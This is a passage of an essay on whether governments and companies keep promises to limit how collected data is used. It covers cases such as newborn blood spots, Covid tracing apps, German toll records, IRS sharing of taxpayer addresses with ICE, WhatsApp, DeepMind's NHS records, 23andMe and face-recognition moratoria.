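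New Jersey tests every baby for 61 disorders and, until 2024, kept the blood spots for 23 years. In August 2021, state police subpoenaed the screening laboratory for the blood of a child born in 2012, according to Law360's *NJ Suit Shines Light On Police Use Of Infant Blood In Probes*. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender said in a lawsuit that the police wanted to use the child's DNA to tie the father to a 1996 crime, and that the state had collected the blood without the parents' informed consent.

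Two parents sued the state in 2023 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In June 2024 the attorney general ordered police seeking blood spots to use a search warrant or a court-issued subpoena for medical records, except in cases of missing people and unidentified bodies. Police could no longer rely on a grand jury subpoena, which prosecutors can obtain without a judge's approval. He wanted police to seek the spots only in "genuinely exceptional circumstances", The Jersey Vindicator reported. On the same day, the health department cut the time it keeps most identified spots to two years (*Public Notice of Change to Newborn Screening Program's Retention Policy*, 2024). The parents still opposed the policy and filed an amended complaint in October 2025.

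The shorter retention period probably protects families more than the attorney general's order does. A later attorney general can withdraw the order, and a judge can approve a warrant, but neither can recover a blood spot that the laboratory has destroyed. If the two-year limit had applied in 2021, the police would have found no sample from a nine-year-old child. Lawsuits have also pushed other states to destroy samples. Texas, which had supplied several hundred samples to a military DNA laboratory, destroyed 5.3 million, Minnesota destroyed 1.1 million, and Michigan agreed to destroy 3 million, according to the Institute for Justice (2023). Doctors and researchers lose access to the destroyed samples too.

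### Police searches of passport and driver photographs

Britain's 2012 Act covered DNA and fingerprints but not photographs, which police can now search in much the same way using face recognition. Most of these searches use pictures of people police have arrested, and millions of the pictures show people who have not been convicted. Police ran 252,798 face recognition searches on the Police National Database in 2024, up from 138,720 the year before, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*.

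Police also ask the Home Office, the interior ministry, to search photographs people supplied for their passports. *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*, by Wilding and Hymas, first made this public in January 2024 and put the number of passport holders in the database at 46 million. Requests to search it rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023, and there were another 377 in 2024 up to October. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained these figures, which Biometric Update reported in *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge*. Liberty Investigates gives a higher total of more than a thousand over two years. Searches of immigration photographs rose from 16 in 2023 to just over 100 in 2024.

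These numbers are far smaller than those for the police's own database, partly because of the rules on requests. Under the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026), updated in April, police must first exhaust other reasonable ways to identify the person, and an officer of about inspector rank must normally approve the request. The request must concern serious crime, national security or preventing a serious risk to life. "Serious crime" includes any sexual offence, as well as offences that could normally bring two years in prison and involve, for example, violence or large financial gain.

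At least two Home Office staff must then confirm any match. This is a sensible precaution, because if the software wrongly flagged only one in a million faces, a single search of 46 million would still produce about 46 false matches.

The rules for the Home Office's own officers are looser. Guidance the Home Office (2026) issued in August lets immigration and border officers request searches to investigate any crime, or to find out whether someone has sought something "to which the person is not legally entitled". One passage limits searches to serious crime, national security and protecting life, but later passages list these wider purposes, so it isn't clear how much the limit restricts anyone. Some teams can search the immigration photographs directly, but no team outside the Passport Office can do this with passport photographs.

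The police searches of passport photographs are function creep, but they broke no identifiable promise. According to the April guidance, the Passport Office holds the photographs to maintain "a secure passport system and border security", and for related purposes. This statement of purpose does not rule out police searches. The office relies on the Royal Prerogative, a set of old powers that ministers exercise without an Act of Parliament, so Parliament had no list of permitted uses to amend. India's Aadhaar, by contrast, had a statute restricting the sharing of fingerprints and iris scans.

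Driving licences are harder to classify. In 2023 the policing minister, Chris Philp, told Parliament that a clause in a bill would let police search driver records by face, according to a parliamentary committee's letter, *Criminal Justice Bill* (Cherry, 2024). That bill fell when Parliament dissolved for an election. The next government introduced a similar clause, but its policing minister said that police did not match faces against driver photographs and that the clause "will not change that", as quoted in Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on Crime and Policing Bill for Committee Stage* (2025). The minister was describing current practice and the effect of one clause, and did not say that police would never search the photographs, although many drivers would hear the statement as a promise.

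Members of the House of Lords tried to turn the assurance into law. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Doocey argued that if the government had no plans for face searches, it should have no trouble accepting a ban on them. Baroness Fox pointed out that police chiefs had told a parliamentary committee they wanted access. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, replied that ministers would have to set out the details in regulations, which Parliament could then debate. He was right about the procedure, but Parliament very rarely rejects regulations and cannot normally amend them. The Lords rejected the ban by 123 to 40, according to Biometric Update's *UK Lords reject bid to block police facial recognition searches*.

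The public may be more relaxed than campaigners about police searching photographs collected for other purposes. In a survey cited in the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), 68 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with police searching passport photographs, and 67 per cent with searches of driver photographs. But people who are comfortable with a search for a murderer may not agree to searches for shoplifters. The Passport Office also keeps its photographs for 80 years, so people who supply one today cannot know what police will want to use it for in 2100.

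On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a legal code of practice and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. Until Parliament passes the law, the Home Office can change the rules for passport and immigration searches by issuing new guidance. The April guidance, for instance, allowed immigration staff to give police a match along with the person's name, date of birth and sex marker.

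## Does writing a promise into law make it last?

The members of the House of Lords who wanted a statutory ban on face searches of driver photographs thought a law would be worth more than a minister's assurance. Covid-19 contact tracing allows a rough test of that belief. In 2020 many governments built systems to find people who had been near someone infected, and promised to use the records for nothing else. The systems did similar work in the same emergency, but only some governments put the promise into law.

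### Contact tracing under different rules

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in March 2020. When two users came close, their phones or tokens exchanged Bluetooth signals, so that health officials could trace one if the other tested positive. The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, gave an assurance about the data at a press conference on 8 June 2020, according to MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access Data*. He and other ministers said publicly that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

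On 4 January 2021 a member of Parliament asked whether the police could also obtain TraceTogether data. Tan (2021), a junior minister, replied in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain "any data" for an investigation. They had already done so once, in a murder inquiry. Balakrishnan told Parliament that he had forgotten about the Code when he gave his assurance. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member asked why nobody else in the government had noticed for months.

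In MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the digital ministry's website, the government admitted its "error in not stating" that the Code applied. It kept the police's access but took an urgent bill to Parliament on 1 February to limit that access to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. The law therefore protected people less than the original assurance had, though more than the Code did.

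In November 2020, Western Australia's health department launched SafeWA, an app people used to scan a code whenever they entered a shop or café. They had checked in more than 245 million times by the following June, according to InnovationAus' *WA Police accessed COVID check-in app data*. The state government had intended the records for contact tracing, but the police used them to investigate serious crimes and refused the government's request to stop. The police commissioner had advised the premier that officers could lawfully access any information "unless it is expressly unlawful", as quoted in iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

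In mid-June 2021 the Western Australian government introduced a bill to make it unlawful for police to obtain data from SafeWA, the state's COVID-19 check-in app. The government said police had obtained data twice, but the state's Auditor-General later counted three occasions, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*.

Australia's federal government had passed a law for its own app, COVIDSafe, a year earlier. The app came out on 26 April 2020, and from 16 May anyone who used its data for a purpose the law did not allow could go to prison for up to five years. The Act also overrode any existing law that would have let the police obtain the data, and a later Act could restore access only if it said so expressly. The privacy regulator reported every six months and recorded no breach. The inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies found that they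 had incidentally picked up some of the data while collecting other material, but saw no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. The government shut the app down on 16 August 2022.

In Germany, restaurants had to take their guests' contact details and keep them for up to a month. The police sometimes asked for the lists. Niedernhuber (2020), in *Die Verwendung von Corona-Gästelisten zur Strafverfolgung*, argued that this was illegal because no sufficiently specific law allowed it. In mid-November 2020, Parliament expressly banned the practice by amending the Infection Protection Act.

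Within a week, prosecutors in Koblenz had a judge's order to seize contact details anyway. They were investigating threats made to a witness in the city's regional court in October. According to a report to the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, the state parliament, the ban covered only details collected under one paragraph of the new law, and these details had not been collected under that paragraph.

On 29 November 2021 a man fell as he left a restaurant in Mainz, and he died some days later. Detectives looking for witnesses turned to Luca, an app that recorded when guests came and went. Luca encrypted the records so that the health office could not read them without the venue's help. *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (Murphy, 2022) reports that the health office, at the request of the police, simulated an infection at the restaurant to get the records released. The office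 obtained the details of 21 people.

The authorities later admitted that this was illegal. Dieter Kugelmann, the state's data protection commissioner, opened proceedings against them. He complained in *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der Luca-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* that prosecutors and health officials had either not known the law or disregarded it. Police forces in Bavaria, who worked under the same law, reported no use of Luca data and had received written reminders that the ban applied to them, according to the Bavarian parliament (Bayerischer Landtag).

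| System | Promise | Known police access | Lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Ministers' assurance, June 2020 | One murder inquiry | Just under 7 months at most |
| SafeWA, Western Australia | Government assurance, November 2020 | 3 occasions | About 7 months at most |
| Guest lists and Luca, Germany | Statute, November 2020 | Koblenz seizure, then 21 people in Mainz | Under a week, or about a year if Koblenz does not count |
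| COVIDSafe, Australia | Statute, May 2020 | None | 27 months, until shutdown |

The figure for TraceTogether is too high, because Balakrishnan's assurance was wrong when he gave it. In Singapore and Western Australia, a general law already gave the police access to almost any record, and a minister's assurance could not change that law.

COVIDSafe has the best record, but the law may explain little of it. The app kept a user's contacts on the phone until the user tested positive and agreed to upload them. Fewer than 800 people ever did so, so the police had very little useful data to request. SafeWA, by contrast, stored everyone's movements in a central database. A government that passes a strict law early may also be more careful in other ways, and four systems are too few to separate these explanations.

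Statutes may also seem more effective than they are, because breaches of them are harder to discover. Police officers who think their access is lawful have little reason to conceal it, and ministers will confirm it if asked, but officers who know they are breaking a law have good reason to keep quiet.

The comparison is more informative about what happened after the police got the data. In Western Australia, the police could refuse the premier's request to stop because they had done nothing illegal, while in Mainz the authorities had to admit they had broken the law.

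### Germany's lorry tolls

Germany has charged lorries for using its motorways since January 2005. The system uses satellite positioning to record where and when each lorry travels, and enforcement cameras photograph vehicles, sometimes with the driver visible. Police could use these records to reconstruct a lorry's journeys, so before the tolls started, Parliament restricted how the records could be used.

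The first version of the restriction lasted about sixteen months. The toll law of April 2002 let officials use the data "exclusively" for charging and checking tolls. In August 2003 someone stole a container lorry with a toll unit on board, and a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of its toll data. The judge interpreted the restriction narrowly in light of the code of criminal procedure.

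Parliament tightened the toll law's wording in 2004 at the suggestion of the federal data protection commissioner. According to *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005), a paper by the German parliament's research service, the new sentence prohibited any "transfer, use or seizure" of the data under other laws. Germany's general data protection law made an exception for prosecuting crimes, but the toll law's ban took precedence over it because the toll law was more specific and more recent.

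Late in 2005, a legal ban stopped prosecutors from using toll data to investigate a driver who had killed someone with his lorry. The research service concluded that the ban was constitutional in that case because the police had other ways to investigate. It thought the ban's constitutionality would be more doubtful if toll data were the only way to solve a murder, and suggested that Parliament consider relaxing the ban.

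Politicians and police chiefs have tried several times to do so:

- An interior minister announced that his ministry was drafting a bill to lift the restriction. Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer*, a protest by a civil liberties group, replied that Parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the restriction applied.
- In November 2014 the head of the federal criminal police asked for access in exceptional cases of very serious crime. The transport minister, who was planning a toll for cars, answered that his ministry would release toll data "under no circumstances", according to a paper of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. The car toll never started, so nobody tested his promise.
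- In June 2017 justice ministers from the German states pressed for access. A page on the liberal party's website, *Mautdaten*, called the idea a breach of promise and unconstitutional.

The 2017 proposal had a strong case behind it. Toll records from Austria, where the police could obtain them, had just helped detectives trace a lorry driver who murdered a jogger near Freiburg. The best argument against access is that it exposes other drivers' journeys to the police. In an earlier murder case, the police knew only that the killer might be a lorry driver. Humanistische Union's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* pointed out that using toll records would have meant searching the journeys of hundreds or even thousands of uninvolved drivers.

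None of these attempts is known to have succeeded. Toll Collect, the operator, tells drivers in *Data protection* that it uses the data only for billing and that the law strictly prohibits passing it on. Parliament amended the toll law again in December 2025, but the bill's new data powers were for enforcing the toll. The 2004 promise therefore appears to have lasted 22 years so far.

The ban has hindered the police less than they feared, because they found a substitute. In 2012 and 2013, around 90 officers were looking for a man who was shooting at vehicles on German motorways. They traced him with hidden cameras that read number plates, according to another paper of the Deutscher Bundestag. Such cameras can record any vehicle that passes, so the police watched more people than they would have by using the lorry drivers' toll records that the ban protects.

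### American tax returns

Before 1976 a US president could open tax returns to other parts of the government by executive order. In 1973 Richard Nixon let the Department of Agriculture inspect farmers' returns, and his aides tried to have the Internal Revenue Service investigate people on a list of his political enemies. Congress responded in 1976 with section 6103 of the tax code, which makes returns confidential unless the code itself allows disclosure.

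The IRS wanted immigrants who were in the country illegally to pay tax, so in 1996 it created a separate taxpayer number for people who could not get a Social Security number and encouraged them to file. It assured them that their information was for tax purposes only, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses*. This assurance went further than the statute, which has an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

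Under that exception, an agency generally needs a judge's order to see what a taxpayer has told the IRS, but a written request is enough for information from other sources. Congress also made a written request enough for the taxpayer's name and address, even though these usually come from the taxpayer. The request must include the person's name and address, so an agency can look up only people it has already identified. The IRS may give its answer only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who must use it solely for that purpose.

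In April 2025 the Treasury Secretary and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed that the IRS would give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people. *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, resigned in protest. ICE then requested the last known addresses of 1.28 million people.

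The IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses in August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that for 42,695 of these people, the IRS matched a name and taxpayer number but never compared ICE's address with its own. ICE only had to put a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, as a stand-in for a postal code. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the addresses it released were based on a request like this, which would be up to about 2,400 people.

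Three lawsuits challenged the sharing of addresses, the first of them filed before the agreement was signed. The courts disagreed about the agreement but mostly ruled against the way the IRS had carried it out:

- In May 2025 a judge in Washington refused to block the agreement in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*. The federal appeals court there upheld her decision on 24 February 2026, calling the text of the exception "crystal clear".
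- On 21 November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, also in Washington, suspended the IRS procedure in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*. She told the IRS to follow the statute strictly and to warn her before making further disclosures.
- On 27 January 2026 Judge Indira Talwani in Massachusetts declined to issue a second order against the IRS, since Kollar-Kotelly's was already in force. On 5 February she barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they had.
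- On 26 February, after the IRS had admitted the faulty requests, Kollar-Kotelly wrote that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times".
- On 8 September 2026 the Washington appeals court unanimously upheld her November order.

The two appeal rulings differ because the judges were considering different things. The first panel found that the written agreement was probably lawful because it largely repeated the conditions in the statute. The second panel considered what the IRS had actually done, which did not meet those conditions.

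The government also appealed against Talwani's order. It argued in August that the law authorised the disclosures and that the organisations had no right to sue, according to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (2026). At a hearing on 7 October, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. No ruling is known to have followed.

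If the assurance to immigrants dates from 1996, it lasted about 29 years. The statute had been in force for nearly 49 years before this breach, but that figure overstates how well it kept tax records private, because Congress kept adding exceptions, such as one for collecting student loans.

### How a statute protects a promise

Once a promise is in a statute, anyone who wants the excluded use normally has to ask for it in public. Each time people tried to open the German toll records, they had to explain why they needed the data, and opponents had a proposal to argue against. British police began searching passport photographs without any such public debate. Debate can help even when it comes late. In Western Australia, the premier had failed to persuade the police in private, but he could change the law once he took the matter to Parliament.

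Penalties give individual officials a personal reason to keep the promise. In the United States, a federal employee who wilfully discloses a tax return can go to prison for up to five years. In its September ruling, quoted in FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026), the appeals court warned IRS staff of "steep civil and criminal consequences". It added that the agency was "now on notice twice over", so an official could hardly claim afterwards to have misunderstood the rules.

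A penalty works only if somebody enforces it, and the government is unlikely to prosecute staff for following its own policy, so it helps if people outside the government can sue. The groups that sued in the American cases included a taxpayers' organisation, small businesses and a telephone workers' union. Since they could sue on their members' behalf, no immigrant had to come forward by name. The lawsuits also made the government disclose how it had shared the data. It told a judge that a single ICE employee had received about 47,000 of the IRS's answers, and an IRS official had to describe the matching procedure under oath. Singaporeans who had relied on a minister's assurance had no comparable way to find out how the police were using their data.

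### How a statute fails

Exceptions in a law limit how far it protects people. The immigrants who filed tax returns had heard that their information was for tax purposes only, and few probably knew about an exception for criminal investigations. Overstaying a visa is normally a civil matter, so the exception should not cover ordinary deportations. But a single ICE request listed more than a million names, so the IRS could hardly check whether ICE was really investigating each person for a crime.

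Legislatures can also pass a later law that overrides the promise, as Congress did with the census in 1942 and Germany did with its tax number in 2021. The COVIDSafe Act made this slightly harder by requiring any later Act to override it explicitly. Such a clause stops a government from overriding the promise through general wording about police powers, but a majority can still do so openly.

Officials may not need a new law if they can reinterpret the old one. The IRS had earlier interpreted the exception more strictly. In *Centro*, the challengers cited that history, but the appeals court gave it little weight and relied on the text. Decades of cautious practice had therefore given immigrants less legal protection than they probably supposed. The Koblenz prosecutors likewise needed only a narrow reading of the German ban. The best defence against this is precise drafting, which Germany's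 Parliament attempted after the Gummersbach ruling. An express ban on seizing toll data under any other law left judges almost no room for interpretation, whereas a general statement that officials may use the data only for tolls had left some.

Even a clear breach may bring only a weak remedy. American taxpayers can claim at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, or nearly $43 million for 42,695 disclosures. But the government has a defence if its staff misread the law in good faith, and an immigrant who fears deportation may not want to sue. In Mainz, the proceedings could not undo the interviews police had already held with the restaurant's guests.

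Courts also take time, and an order may bind only the agency being sued. ICE was not a defendant in Kollar-Kotelly's court, so she could not order it to stop using the addresses. She told the Treasury Secretary to pass on to ICE her conclusion that the IRS had probably supplied them illegally, according to TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS updates after court filings* (2025). ICE remained free to use them until Talwani's order, which came six months after the IRS began handing them over. A later ruling that ICE should never have had an address would do little for anyone it had already found and deported.

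## What happens to a company's promise when its owner, market or customers change?

Few company promises are backed by statute, so most depend on who runs the company and what those people gain by keeping the promise. A takeover or bankruptcy can put new people in charge, and a new market can change what the existing leaders want.

### WhatsApp under Facebook

WhatsApp, a messaging app launched in 2009, carried no advertising and charged users $1 a year after a free first year. *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that one founder, Jan Koum, kept a note from the other, Brian Acton, taped to his desk: "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!"

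In February 2014 WhatsApp's founders agreed to sell the company to Facebook, which made its money from advertising. They told users in their announcement, reprinted by NDTV, that "nothing" would change for them and that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". A month later co-founder Jan Koum answered sceptics in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*. "Our principles will not change," he wrote, and he called speculation to the contrary "baseless and unfounded". He was more careful about data, stating an intention rather than making a promise. He said WhatsApp did not collect people's birthdays, home addresses or locations and had "no plans to change that".

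WhatsApp promised in its privacy policy not to collect, sell or share users' information without their consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) describes a letter in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took the position that WhatsApp's sale to Facebook did not cancel this promise.

On 25 August 2016, two and a half years after the assurance that nothing would change, WhatsApp announced that it would connect users' phone numbers with Facebook's systems so that Facebook could suggest friends and show "more relevant ads". Facebook would also learn when people had last used the app and what kind of phone they had (Meyer, 2016). Existing users could opt out within 30 days of accepting the new terms (DW, *WhatsApp to share user numbers with Facebook*, 2016).

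EPIC (2016), a privacy group, complained to the FTC. WhatsApp could reply that it had asked everyone to tap "Agree", which is a weak form of consent. But many people evidently didn't take in what they had agreed to. When another change of terms caused an uproar in early 2021, the digital rights group EFF pointed out that the "extreme changes" had happened more than four years earlier.

In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading the officials who reviewed the merger, not for breaking this assurance, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). Facebook had told them in 2014 that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically. The Commission found that such matching was already technically possible and that Facebook staff knew it.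 It let the merger stand because it had also assessed the deal on the assumption that matching would happen, and it described the fine as unrelated to any privacy issues. The finding still matters for judging the 2014 assurances, because it shows that Facebook already had a way to match the accounts while Koum was telling users that nothing would change.

The promise about advertising lasted longer, although WhatsApp soon gave up the income that had paid for it. In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its subscription fee, saying that many users had no bank card and feared losing touch with their friends (WhatsApp, 2016). Acton proposed charging people who sent more than a set number of messages. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told him this would not scale. Acton says he replied that she meant it would not make as much money. He left in 2017 and Koum in 2018.

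On 16 June 2025 Meta, formerly Facebook, announced advertisements in WhatsApp's Updates tab, which 1.5 billion people used every day. Meta's *Helping You Find More Channels and Businesses on WhatsApp* (2025) says that chats remain free of advertising and that the company does not use personal messages to choose which ads people see. Read literally, the 2014 promise of no ads "interrupting your communication" therefore still holds. But an investor in WhatsApp wrote in 2014 that Facebook had also assured the founders it would keep the app ad-free. That assurance lasted a little over eleven years. WhatsApp had already narrowed its public promise by 2016, when it offered only an experience without "third-party banner ads and spam".

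WhatsApp's promise about the content of messages has held up best. In 2016 the company finished introducing end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Meta could learn a lot about who was using the app and when, but it had no readable messages to give its advertising staff.

### NHS patient records and Google

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, built an app called Streams to warn hospital staff when a patient's kidneys were failing. In October 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service, sent DeepMind the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, and nobody told the patients. When the details came out in May 2016, people asked what Google wanted with patients' medical histories.

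In July 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. In November he added in *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* (Suleyman, 2016) that the hospital and nine outside reviewers would be able to examine a log of every access to the data.

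In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind's health unit could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, told it to do something "which it has promised not to do today". The panel also asked what a new chief executive could undo. It noted that a breast-screening project would use Google's cloud service, which some people might already regard as a breach of DeepMind's promise. The panel did not think this put anyone's data at risk, but it wanted DeepMind to explain in plain language what "never be connected" meant. It also urged DeepMind to find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

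King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, replied that DeepMind's contracts allowed it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. This was a good answer about data, but it did not stop Alphabet from reorganising its subsidiaries five months later. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, announced that the Streams team would join Google, while patient data would remain under the hospitals' "strict control". According to Computer Weekly, DeepMind also promised to keep the data "strictly separate" from Google's other projects.

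The hospitals did have a say, because Google needed new contracts with them. DeepMind completed the transfer only in September 2019, after giving them time to decide (DeepMind, 2019). Five of the six NHS trusts involved signed, and the sixth, Yeovil, said it did not need Streams. According to Royal Free London, the regulator had told the trust in July that it had no outstanding concerns about how the app was handling personal data.

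Nobody is known to have linked the patient records to Google accounts or used them for advertising. In their 2017 report, quoted by TechCrunch, the reviewers found no sign that DeepMind's health unit was sharing data with Google. The proven fault came before the promise. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded that the hospital had lacked a proper legal basis for letting DeepMind test the app on patients' records. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, admitted that they had underestimated the rules on patient data and had thought too much about doctors and too little about the public.

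One of the patients, Andrew Prismall, later sued on behalf of all 1.6 million. The Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024) records that the original agreement entitled Google and DeepMind to use the data for more than direct patient care, including to improve their commercial prospects. Google's witness said that testing had involved the records of only 200 to 300 people, while Prismall's lawyer said it had involved all 1.6 million. The judges did not need to settle this dispute to reject the claim. They rejected it because a case brought in this form could succeed only if every patient had a realistic claim, and they left open whether individuals might win on their own.

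How long the promise lasted depends on how it is read. Suleyman had ruled out any association with Google "products or services". Taken literally, that lasted a little over three years, until Streams became a Google product in September 2019. If he meant only that nobody would combine hospital records with Google's data about its users, there is no known breach, and the Royal Free had stopped using Streams by January 2023. His words favour the first reading, though the second is probably closer to what patients feared.

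### 23andMe's bankruptcy

Unlike WhatsApp and DeepMind, which had rich owners with plans for them, the genetic testing company 23andMe ran out of money. When it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, its most valuable asset was the data of about 15 million customers.

Selling that data did not in itself break a promise, because the company's privacy policy had warned customers that a bankruptcy sale could include their information and that the policy would still apply to it afterwards. American bankruptcy law gives some further protection. A company that has told customers it won't transfer their data generally cannot break that promise in a bankruptcy sale unless a court appoints an ombudsman to advise on privacy and then approves the sale. Congress added this rule in 2005, after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer details it had promised never to share.

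The drug company Regeneron first won the auction for 23andMe with a $256 million bid. A non-profit set up by Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then outbid it with $305 million, and a judge approved the sale in June 2025. More than two dozen states had gone to court to object, arguing that nobody should sell people's genetic data without asking them first.

23andMe's buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, including customers' right to delete their data and withdraw from research. It also accepted limits on passing the data on in any later sale or bankruptcy. These terms were part of a court-approved sale, so they were harder to drop than an ordinary policy, which 23andMe could have revised by itself. But they mostly preserved the old promises and their exceptions. Customers who wanted more certainty had to delete their data, and by June about 1.9 million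 had asked to.

### Police face recognition at IBM, Amazon and Microsoft

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the United States. Studies had already found that some face recognition software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Within three days in June, three large companies limited their face recognition businesses.

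IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition and opposed using the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed the technology.

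Amazon's moratorium on police use of its face comparison technology is the clearest case of a limit that outlasted its term. Amazon said it would last a year, and hoped Congress would act in that time. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. It was still in Amazon's service terms in 2025, four years after the company could have let it lapse without breaking its promise. But the terms only bar police departments from comparing faces in criminal investigations, with an exemption for finding missing people. In January 2024 it emerged that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons and nudity, which the moratorium does not obviously cover.

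Microsoft promised to keep its ban until Congress passed a federal law, which Congress had still not done by 2025. In 2024 Microsoft widened the ban by changing the rules for its OpenAI service, through which customers use OpenAI's models, to forbid face recognition by or for American police. Police in other countries face fewer restrictions.

IBM's record is the weakest of the three. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, which would let police and immigration staff match photographs of faces as well as fingerprints. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 position because the system was not general-purpose and did not conduct mass surveillance. That is defensible given the wording of Krishna's letter, but few people who read the headlines in 2020 would have expected IBM to work on police face matching three years later.

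Amazon and Microsoft could keep their limits for so long partly because doing so cost them little money, as police face recognition was a very small part of either business. The limits also made little difference to American police, who could buy from specialist firms such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia and went on using face recognition.

### Axon's body cameras

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the largest American supplier of police body cameras, had more to lose from such a promise because police forces are its main customers. In June 2019 its outside ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, saying the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell face matching on its cameras "at this time".

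In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise faces. Up to 50 officers took part, and the software checked the faces of people they met against a watch list of roughly 7,000 people. Officers received no alerts on the street, and staff reviewed the matches later. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, described the trial as early research, not a product launch.

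In 2019, Axon said that it would not sell face recognition on its cameras for the time being. It kept the feature off them for about six and a half years, then ran a trial in 2025. Strictly speaking, the trial did not break the promise, which was temporary and covered only sales. The cautious wording allowed Axon to get credit for a refusal and still run the trial later without withdrawing anything.

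### The robot makers' pledge

A company that gives up a market alone may leave it to a rival. In October 2022 six robot makers tried to avoid this by making a joint pledge. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. They also promised to review, "when possible", how customers planned to use the robots.

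None of the six is known to have built an armed robot since, even though two of them have changed owners. Rockwell Automation, an American industrial company, bought Clearpath in 2023, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic had taken over most of Open Robotics' staff a few months earlier.

A company's promise is most vulnerable to what customers do with its product. In 2023 US marines fired a rocket launcher mounted on a small Unitree robot dog. The following year the Chinese army displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia, and observers thought it also looked like a Unitree machine. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. That may well be true, since anyone can buy its cheaper models from a shop or dealer. A maker that sells robots like household electronics can hardly vet each buyer, whereas Boston Dynamics charges tens of thousands of dollars for its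 robot dog and knows most of its customers.

The pledge also had no inspectors or penalties, and the companies most interested in weapons never signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American rival, had shown a robot dog carrying a rifle at an army trade show a year earlier. The signatories sold mainly to factories, warehouses and researchers, so they gave up little by signing, and they had a good commercial reason to stop the public from associating their products with guns.

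### Do ethics boards and founders protect a promise?

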